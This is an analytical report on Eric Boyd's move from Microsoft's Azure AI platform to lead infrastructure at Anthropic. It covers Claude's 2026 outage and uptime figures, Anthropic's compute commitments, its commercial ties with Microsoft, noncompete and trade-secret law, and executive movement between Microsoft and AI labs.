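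Boyd may also lack experience with large training runs, since a separate team was responsible for Microsoft's AI supercomputers. Most of the models that his group helped customers train were presumably much smaller than Claude. Anthropic already had people who knew how to train frontier models, so it may have wanted Boyd more for his experience with customers and large engineering teams.

Anthropic serves far fewer models than Foundry. It mainly serves a few versions of Claude, each with heavy traffic, so its engineers can spend far more time on each one. Cutting the cost of serving customers by 1% would have saved Anthropic up to about $30 million in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's researchers can also design the next Claude to suit the chips it will run on, whereas Boyd's group at Microsoft had to work with models that OpenAI had already built.

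However, Anthropic has less control over the machines it uses than Microsoft does. Microsoft could send its own staff to repair a fault in an Azure data centre, while Anthropic rents its chips, buildings and power (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). When a rented machine breaks, Boyd's engineers can move the work elsewhere, but they generally have to wait for the provider to fix the machine.

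This may change somewhat under Anthropic Direct, a plan to rely less on the big cloud companies by leasing capacity in data centres set up for Anthropic. Forlini reports that outside partners will still find sites and power, and manage the buildings. Anthropic would have more say over the equipment inside, and its engineers might have to take on work that Amazon, Google and Microsoft now do. Anthropic has not said publicly whether that work would go to Boyd's team or Brown's.

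## Has Claude's service kept up with demand since Boyd arrived?

Claude failed often during Boyd's first four months at Anthropic, but it has become noticeably more reliable since August 2026. Demand kept growing, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than three and a half times its revenue in the first. Boyd may deserve some of the credit for the improved reliability, but Anthropic also rented much more computing power in those months, which is mainly another team's job.

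### The shortage in April 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced on 6 April, the day before Boyd started, that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. More than 1,000 businesses were each spending over $1 million a year on Claude, twice as many as in February. A fast-growing company's run rate can be well above what it has earned. Anthropic's later accounts imply revenue of about $4.7 billion for the first quarter, a rate of about $19 billion a year.

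The Information reported that Claude's uptime had slipped because capacity was not keeping pace with demand, which came largely from Anthropic's coding tools. The next model, Claude Mythos, could make the shortage worse. In a draft blog post it accidentally made public, Anthropic described Mythos as very expensive to serve and wrote that the model would have to become much more efficient before a general release.

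Customers noticed the shortage through periodic outages and tighter limits on how much they could use Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (23 April 2026). Some developers also accused Anthropic of quietly downgrading Opus 4.6, then its flagship model.

Anthropic's caution about buying compute probably contributed to the shortage. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If it orders too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said Anthropic therefore planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible. Taken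 literally, this means that demand should exceed the plan about nine times out of ten, so some shortage was likely even if Anthropic's engineers did everything right.

A company in this position has few good choices. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said it could limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive compute elsewhere. Anthropic was already limiting usage in April, and by the summer it was also buying expensive compute.

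### How much failure does 99% uptime allow?

In a 30-day month, a service with 99% uptime is down for 7 hours and 12 minutes, ten times as long as a service with 99.9% uptime, which is down for about 43 minutes.

Anthropic's status page gives uptime for the previous 90 days, so copies from two dates allow a rough comparison between uptime around Boyd's arrival and uptime later in the summer. The table covers claude.ai, the website where people talk to Claude; the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude; and Claude Code, the programming tool.

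| 90 days ending (2026) | claude.ai | Claude API | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | 98.82% | 99.17% | 99.02% |
| 26 August | 99.36% | 99.46% | 99.38% |

The figures to 10 June, from Anthropic's status page in June (2026), cover 25 days before Boyd joined and 65 days after, so they only partly reflect his time there. The figures to 26 August, from Anthropic's status page in August (2026), fall entirely after he joined. The two periods overlap by almost two weeks.

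For claude.ai, these percentages equal about 25.5 hours of downtime in the 90 days to 10 June and 14 hours in the 90 days to 26 August. All three products became more reliable but remained well below 99.9% uptime.

Uptime doesn't measure everything customers care about. Status pages of this kind usually count a partial outage as a fraction of a full one, and they may not count slow answers at all. They also don't count the time customers spend waiting because of usage limits. A company short of servers can improve its uptime by tightening those limits, since fewer requests then reach the servers. It is unclear how Anthropic's limits have changed since April, so tighter limits could account for some of the improvement.

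### What happened after April

Pingoru, a website that tracks outages, has counted the incidents on Anthropic's status page since April. Its *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) covers claude.ai, and its *Claude API Outage History* (2026) covers the API.

| Month (2026) | claude.ai incidents | Hours with an open incident | API incidents | Hours with an open incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 36 | 40 | 33 | 37 |
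| May | 36 | 52 | 30 | 30 |
| June | 43 | 365 | 40 | 366 |
| July | 44 | 63 | 41 | 67 |
| August | 22 | 30 | 18 | 29 |
| September | 9 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| October (to the 25th) | 9 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

The number of incidents rose slightly until July, halved in August and more than halved again in September. June's very high figures in the hours columns are misleading because Pingoru counts every hour in which an incident of any severity is open. Since claude.ai had only about 14 hours of downtime in the 90 days to 26 August, at least one minor incident probably stayed open for many days.

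June was still a bad month, with Anthropic's log listing 20 incidents in the first nine days, including five on 1 June. On 2 June its engineers took more than four and a half hours to put a fix in place. On 5 June a fault hit five models at once. Opus 4.6 recovered in 17 minutes, but Opus 4.5 took 2 hours and 21 minutes.

Although August's total was lower, Anthropic reported trouble with Claude on most days between 12 and 24 August, often with Opus 5 or Fable 5, two of its newest models. On 14 August, a faulty security certificate kept some users from reaching the status page.

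The improvement in September is much clearer. In April and May, claude.ai had an open incident about 6% of the time, and the status page recorded just under 1.2% downtime for a period that includes both months. In September, incidents were open 1.5% of the time. If downtime made up the same share of incident time as before, uptime in September would have been about 99.7%, which means roughly two hours of downtime. The estimate is crude because some incidents are far more serious than others.

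Pingoru's counts depend on what Anthropic chooses to report, so they are not an independent check. If the company had stopped posting small faults, its record would look better without any change in the service. There is some evidence against this, since Anthropic (2026) posted a notice on 10 November about errors that had lasted four minutes on two models.

The first half of November was mostly quiet, apart from the 13th. Users had trouble logging in that morning. Soon after 13:00 UTC, errors spread across claude.ai, the API and Claude Code, and the services took almost two and a half hours to recover. Another fault on 16 November lasted 73 minutes. On 23 November, errors affected all the main Claude models. Anthropic deployed a fix within 18 minutes, but the incident lasted 78 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Each of these three faults lasted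 longer than the 43 minutes of downtime a month that 99.9% uptime allows, although a partial fault counts for less than a complete one.

Anthropic rarely explains in its notices why Claude failed. It typically reports "elevated errors" on certain models and then announces that engineers have found the cause, without naming it. It was more specific about a problem on 12 and 13 November, when many requests failed over more than 24 hours as Claude tried to reach customers' Microsoft 365 mail and calendars. Anthropic attributed this to a fault in Microsoft's service. It also described the errors in the four-minute incident on 10 November as "overloaded", which suggests that demand had briefly exceeded capacity.

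### Where the new capacity came from

In November 2025, almost five months before Boyd joined, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres with Fluidstack, a data-centre company. A year later, this was a small part of Anthropic's promised spending.

Anthropic announced on 6 April that it would add several gigawatts of Google's TPU chips, supplied through the chipmaker Broadcom. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Tom's Hardware put the new capacity at 3.5 gigawatts. It would start to arrive only in 2027, too late to prevent the outages in spring 2026.

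Later in April, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to InterCapital. The contract period began in May 2026. A separate agreement with Google, signed in March, took effect in April. Both agreements may have provided some extra machines during 2026, but it is unclear how many.

SpaceX could help sooner, because it already had large clusters of Nvidia GPUs at its Colossus sites. SpaceX's prospectus lists a contract worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the capacity at more than 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts. Forlini reports that further deals between May and October raised the potential total to $120.5 billion through 2029.

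The arrangement is vulnerable because SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and either side can end the original contract with 90 days' notice. That would give Anthropic very little time to replace 220,000 GPUs.

Anthropic also sought to rent its own data centres. By 11 June it had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases in the United States, totalling over 1 gigawatt, and had discussed having Google guarantee the rent. Boston Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* attributes these details to The Information. In July the data-centre company TeraWulf disclosed a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, which it will deliver in 2027 and 2028.

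On 10 August, Anthropic, Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, announced a larger venture, Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop data centres solely for Anthropic. Macquarie's funds and GIC will own Theseus and provide most of the equity for each project, while Anthropic pays rent (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres*). Theseus can't explain the improvement in September, and because the partners gave no budget, sites, capacity or timetable, it is impossible to say how much it will help later.

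These projects fit the Anthropic Direct plan. Forlini puts the rent under the Direct leases at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Most of the capacity Anthropic has announced since Boyd arrived is still to come. SpaceX's machines are the clearest large addition in 2026.

### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $542 billion to more than $900 billion. They come from different versions of its S-1 and count different things.

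Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion comes from the first version, filed on 26 October. It combines $417 billion of deals with an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for extra capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Forlini writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of deals on 31 December 2025, but the Google and Amazon contracts date from March and April 2026. 31 December is more likely when Anthropic began counting.

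Parekh (2026), in *AI*, added up the commitments to each partner in the same filing and got about $800 billion. His total includes about $161 billion for five-year leases on Google's chips through Broadcom. Forlini's range probably leaves out most of the leases, which would explain much of the gap.

In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic gave its own total of about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after the end of September (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Almost all of this was for compute and infrastructure. A second amendment, on 10 November, raised the total to $900.9 billion.

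EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments that the $895.4 billion total excludes. These payments probably cover the capacity for 2028 to 2031 that Forlini counted. With them, Anthropic's planned spending would exceed $1 trillion.

The timing of the payments matters more than their total for judging Claude's reliability in 2026. Of the $900.9 billion, only $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. About half falls due after 2030, and some payments run until 2045.

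The commitments also vary in how firmly they bind Anthropic. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists minimum commitments of $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, with a smaller one to Microsoft for Azure. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. Although Anthropic had too few servers in April 2026, a fall in demand could leave it paying for capacity it doesn't need.

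### Can Anthropic afford to keep up?

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, including the machines used for research. Its revenue was $11.6 billion, so it spent about 48 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue. Parekh calculates that it spent $2.51 per dollar in the first quarter of 2025.

The ratio does not measure profit, because Anthropic has many other costs, including staff. Its operating profit for the quarter was $974 million, about 8 cents per dollar of revenue. The ratio also does not show the cost of answering customers' requests, which made up less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year.

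Compute spending per dollar of revenue is also a poor guide to the quality of the service. A company that serves more paying customers with the same machines spends less on compute for each dollar of revenue, but has less spare capacity to handle a sudden rise in demand or a broken server. Anthropic spent 48 cents per dollar in the second quarter, when Pingoru counted 115 incidents on claude.ai. In the third quarter, the cost rose to 58 cents and the number of incidents fell to 75.

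Two quarters are too few to establish a pattern, but the reason for the higher cost fits this explanation. Anthropic's compute bill rose 77% in the third quarter, to $9.9 billion, while its revenue grew 47%. Just over half of the bill, $5 billion, was for compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. Some of that $5 billion may have gone to SpaceX. The original SpaceX contract would cost $3.75 billion a quarter at the full monthly price. It has a short notice period, but it is unclear whether Anthropic classes it as short-term.

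Anthropic seems to have paid a high price for much of its improvement. Its operating loss for the quarter was $567 million, which it attributed mainly to the short-term compute and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity from Anthropic Direct. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could afford to wait for that capacity.

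Nolan also reports that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, so usage of Anthropic's systems probably grew faster than sales, which rose 47%.

### How much of this is Boyd's doing?

Four months of frequent failures followed by a marked improvement is about what one would expect if Boyd had made a difference. A new head of infrastructure needs time to learn the systems, decide what to fix and move engineers onto the work.

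The timing also fits the arrival of new capacity. Anthropic began its series of deals with SpaceX in May and spent heavily on short-term compute from July to September. Boyd's team may have helped put the new machines into service, which is difficult when they belong to several companies. But Tom Brown's compute team was mainly responsible for obtaining them, and Anthropic had negotiated some of the other large contracts before Boyd arrived.

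Demand also became easier to plan for. Revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. Anthropic added $5.4 billion in revenue in the third quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second, and had many more machines to handle the extra work. Reliability might have improved in these conditions under almost any competent manager.

The types of failure offer a little more evidence. More GPUs can prevent errors caused by overload, but they cannot fix a broken login system. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) records a failure on 16 July that kept some business customers from signing in, and Anthropic reported more login problems on 16 and 24 August and on 13 November, seven months after Boyd joined. These are engineering problems, and some may be his to solve. However, the total number of incidents fell so sharply in September that extra machines may not be the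 whole explanation. Better testing, safer software updates and faster recovery could all have contributed, and Boyd might well have pushed for any of them.

Boyd's effect on the service is probably positive, but it can't be measured from public information. Patil oversees inference as well as infrastructure, and hundreds of engineers may have worked on the same systems. Anthropic does not seem to have publicly credited Boyd, or anyone else, with the improvement.

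It is also unclear whether Anthropic hired Boyd to fix its service problems. The Decoder's *Anthropic hires Microsoft's Azure AI chief to fix its infrastructure problems* gives that motive in its headline, but the article only notes that he arrived while the company was struggling to keep its services running. Patil publicly explained the hire in terms of meeting record demand and did not describe it as a response to outages.

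Patil's silence about the outages proves little, because a company about to sell shares to the public has good reason to talk about record demand and avoid the word "problems". Claude's uptime had already slipped by the time Boyd arrived, and anyone hired to run its infrastructure would have had to deal with that. The Decoder's headline is a reasonable inference, but it makes the job sound narrower than it is. Anthropic also needed to build systems for several times as many requests, and it would have needed someone to lead that work even if Claude had never gone down.

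## What does the move mean between Microsoft and Anthropic?

Boyd's move probably hurt Microsoft less than a move to a pure competitor would have, because Microsoft also earns money when Anthropic grows. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic, sells it compute, competes with it for customers, and builds products with Claude. These ties predate Boyd's departure, and the commercial ones have grown since. Boyd's knowledge of Microsoft's costs, plans and work for OpenAI is the sensitive part of the move. He can legally use his skills at Anthropic, but not Microsoft's secrets.

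### What Anthropic owes Microsoft

Much of the relationship dates from 18 November 2025, when Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure and to contract for up to one gigawatt more (Anthropic, 2025). Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to THE Journal's *AI Giants Form Partnership with Multibillion-Dollar Investments and Massive Azure Compute Deal* (2025).

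Anthropic's S-1 gave a larger figure for Azure. By October 2026, the company had committed to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by mid-2033, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). The S-1 amendment of 2 November kept that figure, but the one of 10 November raised it to $49.2 billion, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (东方财富网, 2026). *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026), which cites The Information, gives the same $4.3 billion increase. Some headlines, such as Seyfferth's *Anthropic zahlt Microsoft und Google 10 Mrd. Dollar mehr für Cloud* (2026), give a larger increase of about $10 billion because they combine Microsoft with Google.

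The $30 billion and $44.9 billion figures are probably for the same agreement at different stages. Sean dates the Microsoft contract in the S-1 to November 2025, the month of the announcement. The option for another gigawatt left plenty of room to expand the agreement, and Anthropic may have used part of that option, though it does not seem to have explained the increase.

The minimum commitment period began in November 2026. Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the machines. It can end the agreement only if Microsoft seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, but it can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver. Both rights were still in the 10 November version, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). The right to cancel undelivered capacity could prove useful, since Microsoft told investors in late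 October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

Spread evenly, $49.2 billion is about $7.4 billion a year, which is a lot of money for Anthropic but not for Microsoft. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put the commitment at about 2.1% of Microsoft's annual revenue and found that Microsoft had not named Anthropic in its 2026 filings with the US securities regulator. OpenAI has committed $250 billion to Azure, roughly five times as much. In March 2026 OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the revenue that Microsoft had under contract but had not yet earned, according to *Microsoft reorders Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push*, a Reuters story reposted by LexisNexis.

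The companies have also discussed using Microsoft's own chips, as *Anthropic and Microsoft explore AI chip partnership amid compute crunch* reported in 2026. Microsoft designs the chip, Maia, for its own data centres, and its *Maia 200* presents the latest version as a way to make inference cheaper. The outcome of the talks is unclear. Forlini's list of chips from the S-1 doesn't include Maia, but the list may be incomplete.

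### Investor, customer and competitor

It is unclear how much of its promised $5 billion Microsoft has paid. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its latest funding round included part of the money from Microsoft and Nvidia. Google, another cloud supplier, bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a single agreement in March, Zinner reports. That is about twice what Microsoft promised. Still, Microsoft owns part of Anthropic and gains if the company becomes more valuable.

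Microsoft also sells Claude to its customers. The 2025 deal brought three versions of Claude to Foundry, and Microsoft agreed to keep offering Claude inside its Copilot products, including GitHub Copilot. Early in 2026, Microsoft announced that Anthropic had added tools for healthcare and life sciences to the Foundry version. Azure itself began hosting Claude in June, after Boyd had left.

Copilot Cowork is the clearest example of how the companies' interests overlap. Microsoft introduced it in March 2026, about a month before Boyd changed jobs, and based it on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Claude Cowork can collect figures from several files, put them in a spreadsheet and draft a report.

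Claude Cowork was popular enough to threaten Microsoft's business. An employee who uses it may not need a $30-a-month Copilot subscription, and might eventually spend less time in Word and Excel. Microsoft could keep the subscription and the customer by building a similar tool on Anthropic's technology. Anthropic presumably earns something when people use that tool, but Microsoft controls the product and can replace the model inside it.

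The two companies also compete in other areas. GitHub Copilot competes with Claude Code, and businesses can buy Claude through Foundry or directly from Anthropic. Microsoft is also developing its own models, which could one day replace some of the Claude models it buys.

### What does Boyd know that Anthropic could use?

Anthropic warned investors about this mixture of roles in its S-1. It wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might "gain insight" into Anthropic's business that would help them compete with it. A cloud supplier can see how much capacity a customer orders and when the customer needs it. For example, the supplier might guess from a sudden large order that a new model is coming.

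Boyd took knowledge in the other direction, from supplier to customer. He had spent 11 years running a large part of Microsoft's AI business before he joined Anthropic. Most of what he learned at Microsoft is general skill, which he is free to use. He knows how to organise a team that has to deal with outages at any hour, how to divide GPUs between colleagues and paying customers, and which parts of a model service tend to break as traffic grows. Other experienced engineers know much of this too, and companies hire them for it.

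But Anthropic kept its suppliers' prices secret, even in a prospectus of more than 300 pages. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in the contracts it filed, Anthropic blacked out the price of each group of Google's chips and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding. US securities rules allow this for information that a company treats as confidential and that investors don't need.

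A customer who knew a supplier's costs, or the discount it gave others, could bargain much harder. Prices vary a great deal in this market, as Anthropic's expensive short-term compute shows. A 1% saving on $49.2 billion would be $492 million. It is unclear how much Boyd knew about prices, because he ran engineering rather than sales. But he managed GPU clusters for several Microsoft teams, so he probably knew what they cost to run.

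Microsoft's capacity plans would also be useful to Anthropic, particularly now that Anthropic can cancel blocks of capacity that don't arrive. Here it is harder to separate Boyd's expertise from Microsoft's confidential information. He would be drawing on experience if he told Anthropic that new data centres often open late, but if he remembers from an internal schedule that a particular site will open six months later than Microsoft has told its customers, that is almost certainly confidential.

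The same problem would arise with Maia. Boyd was still at Microsoft when it introduced Maia 200 in January 2026, and his engineers may have tested models on it. He can help Anthropic design good tests for an unfamiliar chip, but he can't pass on Microsoft's unpublished results. Trade secret law can protect even the failed tests, since knowing what doesn't work can save a competitor months.

OpenAI's workloads are perhaps the most sensitive subject, because OpenAI is Anthropic's closest rival. Boyd's group worked on running OpenAI's models efficiently, which must have required some knowledge of how they were built. The group could also see how many Azure customers used each model and how many chips the model needed. From those figures, Anthropic could estimate OpenAI's costs and how far OpenAI could cut prices.

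Much of this information goes out of date quickly. A plan for where to put GPUs in the summer of 2026 was worth little by December. Software methods can stay useful longer, though competitors often discover them independently. The secrets Boyd knew were probably most valuable when he arrived, and each new generation of chips and models makes them less relevant.

### Could a noncompete have kept him out?

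A noncompete is a contract term that bars a departing employee from working for a competitor for a time. The United States has no general federal ban on noncompetes, so the rules depend mainly on the state. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a ban in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked it, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, has treated almost all employee noncompetes as void since the nineteenth century. Since January 2024, state law has applied that rule even when the employee signed the contract elsewhere, and it lets employees sue an employer that tries to enforce a void noncompete.

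Washington State, where Microsoft is based, gave employees less protection when Boyd left. Employers there could enforce a noncompete against someone earning more than about $127,000 a year in 2026 if they had disclosed it properly and its terms were reasonable. Courts presumed that anything longer than 18 months was too long. In March 2026 the state passed a near-total ban that will void noncompetes no matter when the employee signed them, but it takes effect only on 30 June 2027. The ban would therefore not have helped Boyd if Microsoft had gone to court in April 2026.

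Boyd may well have had a noncompete. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would remove noncompetes from its US employment agreements and stop enforcing existing ones, except for partners and executives. Boyd, then a corporate vice president, was senior enough to fall under the exception. But Microsoft first hired him in California, where a noncompete would have been void, so any enforceable restriction would probably depend on what he signed after moving to Washington in 2011. His contract is not public.

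Microsoft went to court over a similar departure in 2005, when Kai-Fu Lee, another corporate vice president, left to run Google's new operation in China. Lee had signed a one-year noncompete, so Microsoft sued him and Google in Washington, while Google brought its own case in California. The Washington judge let Lee start work and recruit staff but temporarily barred him from technical work in areas such as search and speech recognition. The companies settled that December.

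The Lee case is an imperfect guide, since both states have changed their laws and Google was not a major Microsoft customer. But it suggests a possible compromise, in which Boyd could have taken the new job but stayed away from certain subjects for a while. It also suggests that his location matters. California's rule protects him if he works in San Francisco, but a Washington court might still have heard a case about a contract he signed there. He does not seem to have said publicly where he is based.

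Boyd started at Anthropic within days of his farewell post, so no noncompete stopped him from joining. Microsoft may have had no enforceable clause, decided not to use one, or agreed to the move on conditions.

### What trade secret law forbids

Boyd must keep Microsoft's trade secrets even if he never signed a noncompete. Federal law and the laws of both states protect trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A former employee who uses or reveals such information without permission can be liable, and so can the new employer if it knew, or should have known, where the information came from.

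This protection also covers secrets that pass through another company. If OpenAI gave Microsoft confidential details of its models, and Boyd learned them through his job there, OpenAI might have a claim of its own. Microsoft's consent to his new job would not necessarily settle OpenAI's concerns.

An employee can break the law without copying any files. Washington's Supreme Court ruled in *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999) that a memorised client list could be a trade secret, like a written one. But a case about memory is much harder to prove, because remembering a price during a meeting leaves no record. By contrast, after the engineer Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving-car project, investigators found that he had downloaded about 14,000 files. Uber, which had bought his new company, later settled with Google's sister company Waymo for shares worth about $245 million.

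Some employers have argued that a person who takes a similar job elsewhere will inevitably use their former employer's secrets, so a court should block the move. California's courts reject that argument, while the law in Washington State is less settled. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge can restrict a person's new job only on evidence that they threaten to misuse secrets, not merely because they know them.

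New employers usually protect themselves by telling recruits to bring no documents and by keeping them out of certain discussions. It is unclear whether Anthropic kept Boyd out of the talks that led to the $4.3 billion increase in its Azure commitment. Nothing in the public record suggests that he took part in those talks or has misused Microsoft's information.

Anthropic also has reason to care about staff leaving for competitors. Rijo found a new class of voting stock described in the S-1 exhibits, which employees lose if they join a rival. California law generally prevents Anthropic from barring such moves, but the company can still make them less attractive.

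Microsoft does not appear to have objected publicly to Boyd's move, and no lawsuit or restriction on his work is known. This is weak evidence of what happened privately. Microsoft may have been content, or its lawyers may have sent Boyd a firm letter about his obligations. Companies and departing executives often settle such matters privately, and Microsoft and Anthropic would have a strong reason to do so because they have a contract worth tens of billions of dollars.

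### A loss to a rival, or a former colleague inside a customer?

Boyd took his knowledge of how to run a large AI service from Microsoft to a competitor. He can now help Anthropic improve products that take customers from Copilot. He may also help Anthropic depend less on Azure, since someone who has run a cloud service would be useful for Anthropic Direct.

The move could also help Microsoft. Anthropic has to use a large amount of Azure capacity from November 2026, and Boyd knows how Azure operates and whom to call there. If machines perform badly, he can probably explain the problem in terms Microsoft's engineers will recognise, which could save both companies time. Azure has also hosted Claude since June, which gives the two companies' engineers more to work on together.

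But a former insider can also be a difficult customer. Boyd has a good idea of what Azure does well and when its salespeople are promising too much. His job is to get the best result for Anthropic, even if that means sending work to Google or Amazon. There is no evidence that Microsoft encouraged the move or expected favours from it.

The Azure contract limits the financial harm Boyd could do to Microsoft. Anthropic owes the minimum payments even if he moves Claude elsewhere, so he has a reason to use Azure as fully as possible. Microsoft could lose spending above the minimum, or a renewal in 2033, but Anthropic's decisions on both will depend more on price and chip supply than on one executive.

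Microsoft even has a reason to want Boyd to succeed. A minimum commitment gives it a right to be paid, but Zinner points out that this doesn't guarantee Anthropic will have the money. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. If Claude kept failing, some of them would probably leave, and Anthropic would have less money to pay its suppliers. A more reliable Claude makes the Azure contract safer and Microsoft's shares in Anthropic more valuable.

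For Microsoft's finances, then, it is more accurate to see Boyd as a former colleague who now works for a customer. The loss is more serious for the engineering group he left, which must keep OpenAI's models running without him. OpenAI may have had the most reason to worry about the move, because it was Microsoft's largest AI customer and gained nothing when Boyd, who knew its systems, joined Anthropic.

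## Which way do senior people move between Microsoft and the frontier labs?

Senior people have moved in both directions since 2024, but too few moves are confirmed to show that either direction dominates. Microsoft has mostly gained people who build AI models. Those who left it for the labs are a more mixed group, including a researcher, a sales leader and Boyd. Better data exist for ordinary researchers and engineers. There is a strong flow to Anthropic in those data, but it comes mainly from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the data include very little about Microsoft.

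### Into Microsoft

The biggest single move was in March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection AI, a start-up that trained its own models. Nadella told staff on 19 March that Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, would report directly to him and run Copilot and other consumer AI products, according to Sina's *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软* (2026). Karén Simonyan, Inflection's chief scientist, also joined Microsoft. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind but left Google in 2022, so he didn't move to Microsoft from DeepMind.

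Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Britain's competition regulator decided the arrangement amounted to a merger and then cleared it. The move of 70 people from Inflection to Microsoft was therefore closer to an acquisition than to 70 separate job changes.

Microsoft next recruited from Google DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had hired about 24 people from the lab in roughly six months. One was Amar Subramanya, who had led engineering for Google's Gemini chatbot. He stayed at Microsoft less than six months before Apple hired him to run its AI work.

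When Microsoft formed its superintelligence team that November, Simonyan and other senior people in Suleyman's division shifted their focus to it, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). The team therefore started largely with people Microsoft already employed.

The largest known group of outside recruits came in 2026 from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its models and training data for anyone to use. GeekWire reported in March that Farhadi, the institute's former chief executive, was joining Suleyman's division with three colleagues. Farhadi and two of the colleagues, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, kept their university posts. GeekWire later counted at least ten former Ai2 people at Microsoft, including the core of the group behind OLMo, the institute's main language model.

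Farhadi was leading the superintelligence team by late August, according to Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). It is unclear whether he took over from Suleyman or runs the team under him.

| Date | Person | Old job | New job at Microsoft | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive, Inflection AI | Head of Microsoft AI | Sina |
| March 2024 | Karén Simonyan | Chief scientist, Inflection AI | Chief scientist, Microsoft AI | Axios |
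| July 2025 | Amar Subramanya | Engineering head for the Gemini chatbot, Google DeepMind | Corporate vice president | Financial Times |
| July 2025 | Adam Sadovsky | Senior engineer, Google DeepMind | Corporate vice president | Financial Times |
| March 2026 | Ali Farhadi | Chief executive, Ai2 | Corporate vice president, superintelligence team | GeekWire |
| March 2026 | Hanna Hajishirzi | Co-lead of OLMo, Ai2 | Superintelligence team | GeekWire |
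| March 2026 | Ranjay Krishna | Leader of the Molmo image-and-text models, Ai2 | Superintelligence team | GeekWire |
| March 2026 | Sophie Lebrecht | Chief operating officer, Ai2 | Superintelligence team | GeekWire |

Ai2 is not a frontier lab. Its board chair said in 2026 that a nonprofit could hardly afford research at the largest scale, and its main funder was moving towards applied projects. If the table covered only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it would list only the two engineers from DeepMind. GeekWire also wrote that Microsoft had hired researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not name them or say how many there were.

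### Out of Microsoft

Sébastien Bubeck, a vice president of research on generative AI, left Microsoft for OpenAI in October 2024. He had led work on Phi, a family of small language models that Microsoft trained itself. Reuters reported the move. Microsoft confirmed it and said it expected to keep working with him through its partnership with OpenAI.

Roger Yu's departure is less famous but more similar to Boyd's. Yu, vice president of engineering for Azure AI Core, left for Google in April 2025 after nearly 23 years at Microsoft, according to CRN's *25 Big Microsoft Executive Departures So Far In 2025* (2025). His team of more than 100 engineers worked on the Azure OpenAI service and Azure Machine Learning, both part of Boyd's platform. Yu became a senior director of engineering at Google, but it is unclear whether his job is connected to DeepMind.

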